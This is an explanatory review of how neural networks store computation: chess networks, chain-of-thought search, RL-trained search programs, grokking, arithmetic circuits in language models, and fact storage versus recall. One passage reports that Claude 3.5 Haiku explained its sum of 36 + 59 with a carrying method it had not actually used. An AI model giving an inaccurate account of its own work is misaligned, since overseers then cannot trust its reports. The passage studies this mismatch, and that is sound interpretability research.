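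The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, and the network usually chose quiet moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the internal numbers to counter that preference, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles, so it computes more than it can put to use. They also report that Leela's search would have put almost all its weight on the correct move in these positions, so the error lies in what the network learned rather than in its training target.

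### Chain of thought as search at run time

A language model that writes before answering can recover part of what amortisation removed. It can propose an answer, check it, reject it and propose another:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_k\}} \hat{U}(s,a)$$

The model generates the k candidates itself, and Û is its own evaluation of them. In the courier example, the model might write out five of the 720 orders, add up the distances and keep the shortest. Conjecture's post describes chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

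The return to search is only partial because the model learned every part of the process in training. It can't choose a candidate that it never proposes, and a faulty check can eliminate the right one. It also has to keep track of what it has tried by rereading its own text, whereas a chess program that searches does this with ordinary code. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's move-choosing network had a rating of 2292 by itself, while Leela with 400 rounds of search per move had a rating of 2858.

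In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) tried to teach a model to search in writing by training it on written searches for solutions to puzzles from a public competition. He wrote a program to solve each type of puzzle, converted the program's steps into text, and fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights on that text. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, and the model had to finish within 7,680 tokens. The test puzzles came from the same generators as the training puzzles but used different values.

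| Type of puzzle | Solved by the program | Solved by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects | 100% | about 100% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 100% | about 99% |
| Equations with visible digits and hidden operations | 95% | 83% |
| Hidden rules for changing 8-bit strings | 99% | 68% |
| Cryptarithms | 71% | 1–7% |

In a cryptarithm, symbols stand for digits. In the invented example AB ? CB = DD, the question mark stands for an unknown operation. If the operation is addition, 12 + 32 = 44, 13 + 53 = 66 and 14 + 74 = 88 all fit. The solver needs more equations to choose between them, and must backtrack whenever a guess that fits one equation contradicts another. In Patel's puzzles, the numbers may also be written backwards. About a quarter of the puzzles remain ambiguous even after an exhaustive search, which is why the program solves only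 71%.

For most of the other tasks, each line of the written solution follows from the lines before it. For instance, the model works out how far an object falls by getting a constant from one example and applying it to the next. When Patel restricted his cryptarithm program to such steps, without guessing and backtracking, it solved 1 of 659 puzzles.

He tried eleven ways of writing out the search, and none brought the model above 7%. Its arithmetic was correct on 97–100% of the lines he checked, but it often kept or eliminated the wrong candidates. In one case, the model was looking for a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched. The phrase "none matches" had always been true where it appeared in training, and the model had learned to produce it without learning when it applies. Some versions also tried the same guess repeatedly.

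Reinforcement learning didn't help either. The model solved so few real cryptarithms that there was almost nothing to reward.

Patel then gave the model the key to the symbols. Its accuracy was 3% with no key, 5% with half the key, and 57% with the full key. There were only 42 test puzzles, but the jump to 57% is far too large to be chance. This shows that finding the key was the main obstacle, but not exactly why, because having the key also shortens the solution and removes many chances for error.

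Patel concludes that a model can't learn a search as a chain of thought, but his results support a narrower claim. The model solved nearly all the cipher puzzles, which need a limited search through a list of 77 words. With the 8-bit rules, the model reached about 5% accuracy after training on written solutions that jumped straight to the right rule. But when Patel trained it on its own successful attempts, which contained searches it could carry out, accuracy rose from 53% to 68%.

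The competition's winners also kept a small search, short enough for the model to write out. Equations with the same pattern of repeated symbols, such as AB ? CB = DD, have the same possible solutions. The winners therefore did the part of the search that needed the most computation in advance, computing the solutions for 4,205 patterns, and trained the model to memorise the list. The model then recalled the candidates for one equation and checked them against the others, backtracking if necessary. The winning entry scored 92% across all the puzzle types, compared with about 85% for Patel's.

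The evidence comes from one researcher and one set of puzzles, with a single training run for each condition. Three smaller models did no better on cryptarithms after the same training. Two larger models, without fine-tuning, solved 5% and 0% of 20 puzzles under the same token limit. In a test without the limit, the main model solved only 12.5% of 40 puzzles with 32 attempts at each, so the limit explains little of its failure. The larger models might gain more from a higher limit, since one of them ran out of tokens on every puzzle.

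In a side experiment, Patel wrote some of the training solutions in an unfamiliar style, with opening words that the model wouldn't normally use. The model predicted the rest of such a solution with 92–95% accuracy when he supplied the beginning. But when it had to answer on its own, it began in its usual way every time and never used the method it had learned. Although the method was encoded in its weights, the model couldn't access it from the question alone.

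### Writing the search as a program

A model can avoid much of the bookkeeping problem by writing a program that performs the search. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that does the search itself to an interpreter, which works through each case as it arrives, and a model that writes a search program to a compiler, which produces a program once for repeated use.

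They trained a 14-billion-weight coding model on an optimisation problem of their own design. The task is to choose a set of items with the highest total value, where some pairs are worth more or less together, some items require others, and some can't be combined. Picking the items with the highest individual values works badly. For each training problem, the model wrote 64 programs, and reinforcement learning favoured those that obeyed the constraints and found valuable selections. Training lasted only 90 updates and used 360 problems.

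Before training, the model often wrote a version of simulated annealing, a standard search method. The program makes random changes to a selection and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, with a probability that falls as the loss in value grows:

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{\Delta/T} \quad \text{if } \Delta < 0$$

Here Δ is the change in value, and T is a setting that the program gradually lowers. The untrained model could name and outline the method, but it often got this acceptance rule wrong and couldn't reliably write a working version. After training, 99.8% of its valid answers used simulated annealing and handled the constraints properly.

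The trained model's programs came within 5.0% of the best solution found by any of the compared methods. The untrained model fell 28.7% short, even when it wrote 64 programs for each problem and the researchers kept the best. Massoudi and colleagues also took one program from each of three training runs and used it unchanged on all the test problems. These programs met the constraints 97.9% of the time and came within 4.3% of the best solution on average. Running one took about a fifth of a second per problem, while running and comparing the untrained model's 64 programs took 17 seconds. Neither figure includes the time spent writing the programs.

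Reinforcement learning here stored the ability to write a search program, which does the searching each time it runs. The model didn't invent simulated annealing, and the researchers guided it considerably. They penalised programs that only sorted the items by value, and a gentler penalty for breaking the constraints failed. A conventional optimisation program found better solutions than the model's program, but used about six times as much computing time. A smaller test on scheduling problems gave some evidence that the method works on other problems.

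A saved program is much easier to correct than a skill held only in the weights because it is an explicit procedure. A programmer who finds a faulty acceptance rule can change one line, and every later run will use the correction. A developer would have to retrain a network to make the equivalent change, then check that nothing else had changed.

An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) could keep many such programs or written strategies in a skill library and load the relevant one into its context. The library's designer faces choices that Gershman and Goodman described for human memory. Storing a complex result saves more work later but takes more space, which is wasted if the agent can easily assemble the result from simpler ones. Frequently used results are more worth storing than rare ones. The agent still relies on its weights to recognise which entry suits a new problem.

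If the courier's developer had saved the route-finding program as well as training the network, the agent could run the program on the day the bridge closed, but it would first have to notice that conditions had changed.

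## Whether the stored computation is a general procedure or a set of shortcuts

Unlike the courier's network, the search program works for any set of distances. Training might still give a network a procedure as general as that program. Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers know the school method exactly and can compare it with what a network computes. A general procedure gives the right answer for every input the rule covers. A shortcut works for only some inputs or only narrows the range of possible answers, as in "if both numbers are near 50, the sum is near 100".

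### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. Their main network had a single layer and added modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

The finished network treats each number as an angle. With 12 numbers instead of 113, each unit could be a turn of 30°, so that 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. Together they make 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, or 4. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them using a standard identity:

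$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 270° and 210°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, the cosine of 120°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c points in the same direction as the sum. With turns of 30°, the scores are too close together for comfort, since 4 gets 1.00 and its neighbours get 0.87. The network therefore uses several sizes of turn at once and adds the scores:

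$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w_k is the angle for one unit at the k-th size of turn. The next table shows the scores for 9 + 7 when the network also uses turns of 150°.

| Possible answer | Score with 30° turns | Score with 150° turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
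| 0 or 8 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead over the nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1.00. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five sizes of turn, which they call key frequencies. The network's error rose sharply when they deleted any one of these from its output scores. It fell by 70% when they deleted everything else, which is strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way.

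Later work found related methods in other tasks and networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model used the same addition circuit (the part of the network that does the addition) whether the problem gave the numbers directly or through variables. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar trigonometric method in a network that generates images. But changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts those findings and proposes a single abstract algorithm behind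 the variants.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses a method that is general across all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% it never trained on. The method cannot be applied beyond those pairs, because the network cannot take the number 113 as an input or be given a different modulus.

### The delayed jump

The network took time to find this method. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

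Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the network's error with the five key frequencies removed, and again with only those frequencies kept. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually formed and contributed more to the network's answers on the training pairs, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The trigonometric method had therefore formed well before anyone could have detected it from that accuracy.

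The jump depends on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each update. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so once both give the right answers, weight decay favours the method. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the jump never occurred in Nanda and colleagues' networks. With enough training pairs, accuracy on both sets rose together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the network as containing two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises.

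### How language models add

A language model has to learn addition alongside everything else in its training text, and it need not learn a single general procedure for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights, all far weaker than current ones. The models had to solve problems using the four basic operations on whole numbers, answering in a single forward pass. For the main model, Llama3-8B, the numbers and answers went up to 1,000.

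To find the relevant parts of the model, the researchers used the same kind of swap that revealed look-ahead in the chess network. For example, while the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced one component's internal numbers with those from a run on 21 + 17. The components they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. A neuron here is a single internal number that rises when the input matches some pattern.

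Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such rules each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule, although the standard was loose, since a neuron counted if a little over 60% of the problems matched.

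They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. For each problem, they also switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to it, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published intermediate versions, removing 25 neurons with applicable rules per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested. The rules built up gradually across those versions, with no sign of grokking, and no other method replaced them.

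Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and described a method much closer to the clock. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that each model tested represents a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The distance along the spring gives the number's size. The models use four coils, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the position around each coil gives the remainder after dividing by that coil's period. For example, when adding 36 and 59, each unit is a turn of 36° on the coil that repeats every 10, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180° and stands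 for a last digit of 5. The coil that repeats every 100 puts the sum at 342°, which stands for 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so a slightly noisy network would struggle to tell them apart without the coils that repeat more often.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal numbers for one of the two addends with values computed from it. In GPT-J, this restored the correct answer's score about 86% as well as the original internal numbers did, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two addends' helices, so the trigonometric identity is their best guess at how that step works. For integer division and two other tasks, the helix fitted the internal numbers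 less well than a standard statistical summary did.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a shortcut by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, and its response is also a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. On either account, the model combines partial information about the answer in parallel rather than adding column by column from the right.

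### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps. Its activity splits into features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and the researchers traced which features led to the answer. They then altered features in the original model to check the result. For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

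1. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two paths meet, and 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The second path works like one line of the addition table that children memorise. In the school method, children add the right-hand column to get 15 and carry the 1 into the next column, but neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate only has to be close enough to rule out 85 and 105.

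Although these are shortcuts, the model can apply them generally, not only to questions written as sums. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

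The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same two paths.

Claude's explanation described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way Claude had just used. This is probably because Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training text contains many explanations of how to carry, and a model that learns to predict this text learns to write similar explanations. Learning to predict the sums themselves produced the two paths, and nothing in training required the explanation to match them. The bicycle riders who say they balance by shifting their weight also misdescribe how they do something they can do well.

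The mismatch doesn't show that Claude can't carry, since it might have carried if it had written out the columns before answering. It is also little evidence of how well the two paths work on other sums. The question "how did you get that?" is slightly ambiguous too, because people often answer it by showing why a result is right. The finding also covers only one sum in one model, traced with a tool that leaves part of the computation unexplained.

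### Documents that teach a procedure

If language models can write out the school method, some of their training documents must have taught them to. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such documents using influence analysis, which estimates how much a single training document changed the probability of a given answer. The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare. Since this is far too expensive for millions of documents, they used an approximation:

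$$\text{influence}(x) \approx -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

The gradient ∇L(x) describes how training on document x pushes the weights, and ∇f describes which weight changes would make the answer more probable. H measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, which is used to estimate how far the weights would move. The influence is large and positive when training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

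Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

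Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. They found the answers to only two mathematical questions there for the smaller model, and none for the larger. The sample did contain results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but in documents that had little influence.

The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to show a method. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to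 the amount of information in the answer.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from descriptions and examples of procedures instead of retrieving stored solutions. They acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the 5 million they sampled, which are a small part of the pretraining data, but they think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. Some of the overlap between questions also seems to come from the layout of the steps, and they left the documents used in fine-tuning out of the analysis.

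This is compatible with the bag of heuristics, because the two studies cover different parts of solving a problem. Ruis and colleagues analysed whole written solutions, in which the model has to do the steps in the right order, such as subtracting before multiplying. Nikankin and colleagues analysed the single pass that produces a result such as 7 − 4 = 3. A model may have learned the order of the steps as a general procedure and still compute each step using shortcuts.

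### Longer and altered sums

Accuracy on familiar problems can't show whether a model uses a general procedure or shortcuts. The grokking network scored perfectly on its training pairs both when it was memorising them and when it was using trigonometry. A better test needs problems on which the procedure and the shortcuts would give different answers, and making the numbers longer is not enough to ensure that.

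An invented shortcut for column addition predicts whether a carry reaches a column from only the three columns to its right. If the digits in each of the three add up to 9, it predicts no carry. This is always correct for numbers of up to three digits. For longer numbers, it fails only when three columns in a row each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them. With random digits, the chance of this at any given column is about 1 in 2,000 (1/1,000 × 1/2). The next table compares this shortcut with the school method and with a version of the school method that has errors in 1% of columns.

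| Method | Three-digit sums | Random 20-digit sums | 55,555 + 44,445 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |
| School method with slips | 97% | about 82% | 100,000, about 95% of the time |
| Three-column shortcut | 100% | over 99% | 90,000 |

The shortcut is more accurate than the careless procedure on random 20-digit sums, so a tester who looked only at how accuracy changes with length would mistake the shortcut for the general procedure. The last column distinguishes the two because its sums require a carry to pass through four digit columns that each add up to 9.

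The type of error also helps show whether a model has learned a general procedure or a shortcut. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers a language model's internal carries from its wrong digits. Assuming the model adds the two digits in each column correctly, a digit that is one too low means it missed a carry, and a digit that is one too high means it added a carry that didn't exist. Random errors would be scattered across the columns, while errors from a shortcut should cluster where a carry has to pass through many columns.

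Some evidence about carries comes from *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, in which Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition with a fixed number of digits. The model processed the digits in parallel, used different methods for different positions, and had high error on one rare kind of sum. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication builds an explicit internal carry if its training examples have a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models don't build one because their training data never required it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites strong evidence that carries remain difficult even for leading reasoning models. It argues that this makes it doubtful the models rely mainly on the addition circuits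 found so far.

The two main studies of language models don't establish whether the stored computation is a general procedure or a set of shortcuts, because both used numbers short enough to be single tokens. Llama3.1-8B, for example, has one token for each number up to 999. A longer number takes several tokens, so the model needs another mechanism to pass a carry between them. Models that use one token per digit, such as Gemma-2-9B, need that mechanism even for 36 + 59.

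A tester can also change the rule instead of the length. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 36 + 57 = 115. Someone who knows the school method only has to carry at 8 instead of 10. A stored rule that 6 + 7 ends in 3 gives the wrong answer.

Hours, days and months are a natural version of this test because they wrap around at 24, 7 and 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B handles all three with the same base-10 addition. To find the month eight months after October, it would compute 10 + 8 = 18 and then convert 18 to June. This final conversion lets the model reuse its old method without changing how it adds. The finding covers only one model and these three cycles.

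A chain of thought can change the result of any of these tests. If a model is given 55,555 + 44,445 and answers 90,000 in a single forward pass, but gets 100,000 when it writes out the columns, its immediate answers probably come from shortcuts, even though it can carry out the general procedure in text.

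## Recalling facts stored in the weights

Facts such as people's birthdays make it easier to study storage and recall separately from calculation, because a model can't work them out the way it may be able to work out a sum it has never seen.

### Memorised biographies and failed questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each. Every biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, opens with her birth date. Her employer, Meta Platforms, appears only in the fifth sentence, which refers to her as "she".

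They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, repeating the set hundreds of times, until the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions but included nothing about the people in the test.

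The models could answer nearly every question they had trained on and almost none about the other people. In one version, test accuracy averaged 9.7% and was highest, at 33%, for birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A network with 682 million weights, or almost 7,000 per person, also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Fine-tuning does not seem to have erased the facts, because a gentler method that froze the original weights and trained a small set of additions helped only slightly.

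To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. A classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, until the point just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had therefore learned something like "the person with this birth date, home town and university works at Meta" and hadn't linked Meta directly to Anya's name, so a question that gives only her name lacks the cues it needs.

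When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%. Five differently worded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order raised it only to 41%. With varied wording and order, the classifiers could identify nearly all the details immediately after the name. This makes sense because, once the sentences are shuffled, the university may come before or after the employer, and the name is the only cue that always comes first.

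Two other changes helped. When pretraining included questions about half of the people, instead of leaving those questions for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. Recall also improved for people with only one biography when other people had varied ones. These were small models trained on artificial text, whereas web pages usually describe well-known people in many ways. But the experiments show that a model can reproduce a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple question about it.

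### Facts learned in one direction

Rewording a fact doesn't necessarily help if the name and description always appear in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, always with the description before the name. They then asked the model for the name given the description, and for the description given the name.

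| Order in the training text | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The score for producing descriptions is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. For the facts that began with a name, the researchers also checked whether the description made the correct name more probable. The correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of even a weak link from description to name.

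Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The training set also included other facts in both orders, which might have taught the models that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help. The models could evidently make the inference, since they easily reversed a statement when it was in the context, but training on a statement in one order didn't teach them the reverse.

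To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the right child for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented celebrities because the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data and included only pairs that it had already got right in one direction.

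How well a model recalls facts in reverse depends partly on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

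### Stored facts that large models can't recall

These experiments used invented facts or small models, so they don't show how often a large commercial model fails to recall something it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 models using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. An "empty shelf" is a fact the model never stored, and a "lost key" is a stored fact it can't recall.

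One article describes Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the bassist's name and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. To test recall, they removed the article and asked who the bassist was, in two wordings. They also asked the reverse question in two wordings: which band had Paterson formed with the former members of Friends Again?

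The model answered each question q eight times, and a language model marked the answers. The grade is the proportion of correct answers, leaving out any that were too vague to mark:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here c_q and i_q are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Calderon and colleagues count a fact f as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two storage tests, which form the set E_f:

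$$\exists q \in E_f: \; g(q) > 0.5$$

They count it as known if the model passes all four recall questions, which form the set Q_f:

$$\forall q \in Q_f: \; g(q) > 0.5$$

They switched thinking off for the storage tests so that a model couldn't reason its way to an answer it had never stored. They ran the recall questions both with and without thinking. The next table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of all facts.

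| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

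The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall roughly 25–33% of them without thinking. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Larger models mainly stored more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it encoded but couldn't recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%.

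Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies suggest a reason, since an obscure fact probably appears in fewer wordings and sentence orders. But page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

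The study also found a much weaker reversal curse than Berglund and colleagues did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direction the article used and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have difficulty recalling it in reverse.

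But the multiple-choice result doesn't establish this. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall that band's bassist in the direction it originally learned and check whether he is Paterson, without needing a link from Paterson to the band. Thinking might help similarly by letting the model propose several bands and check each. Facts on Wikipedia also tend to appear elsewhere on the web, often in the opposite order, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled every mention of their invented celebrities. So the newer study shows that recent models can often answer reverse questions about real facts, but it doesn't show that they can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

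### Whether completing an article tests storage

Having a model complete the original article is a sensible way to test for stored facts because the task closely resembles pretraining. The two storage tests could miss a fact that the model stored from a different text, but this seems uncommon. Gemini-3-Pro failed both storage tests but passed the recall questions with thinking for only 0.3% of facts. The highest figure for any model was 3.2%, for GPT-5-mini.

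A greater concern is that models might pass without having stored the fact. An article's opening, typically about 100 words, gives many hints, and a model that knows the Glasgow music scene might guess the bassist from them. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and encoding was still close to its maximum when they required more than 99% of the marked answers to be correct. Lucky guesses are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could also give the same correct answer eight times through good inference. Testing models on articles about events after their training would check this directly, because any correct completions would have to come from inference.

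The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so the answers aren't obvious from the text alone. But larger models are better at inferring answers as well as storing facts, so some of their advantage could come from guessing.

The definitions also account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two storage tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would count as encoding a fact 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and knowing it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real results aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction.

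GPT-5's score of 82.9% on direct questions gives a fairer comparison, because it covers only the article's original direction and requires correct answers to both wordings of each question. By this measure, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded, even though the answers were the same as in the storage tests. Wording seems to matter little here, as 104 comparisons between differently worded questions found no significant differences. The main change from the storage tests is that the model answers without the article in front of it.

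Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on invented biographies, also depended on context. They would have done very well on a completion test but could not recall the facts from a name alone. "Encoded" therefore covers both facts that the model has linked to a name and facts that it can reach only through a particular passage, so the 95–98% figure doesn't show that models can use nearly all these facts whenever they are relevant. WikiProfile's facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, so models have probably stored less of what appears in obscure documents.

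### How thinking helps with a simple fact

Thinking helps models recall facts, which is surprising because naming a bassist doesn't take several steps of reasoning. Models trained to think also became more consistent, so more varied guesses can't fully explain the improvement. By contrast, when Calderon and colleagues only prompted Gemma to think, it gave the right answer less consistently, though it was more likely to find it at least once.

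Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with thinking switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking made models more likely to give the right answer at least once, even over many attempts. It therefore produced right answers that were otherwise very improbable, as well as making familiar ones more reliable. The gain was no larger on the few questions that required several steps.

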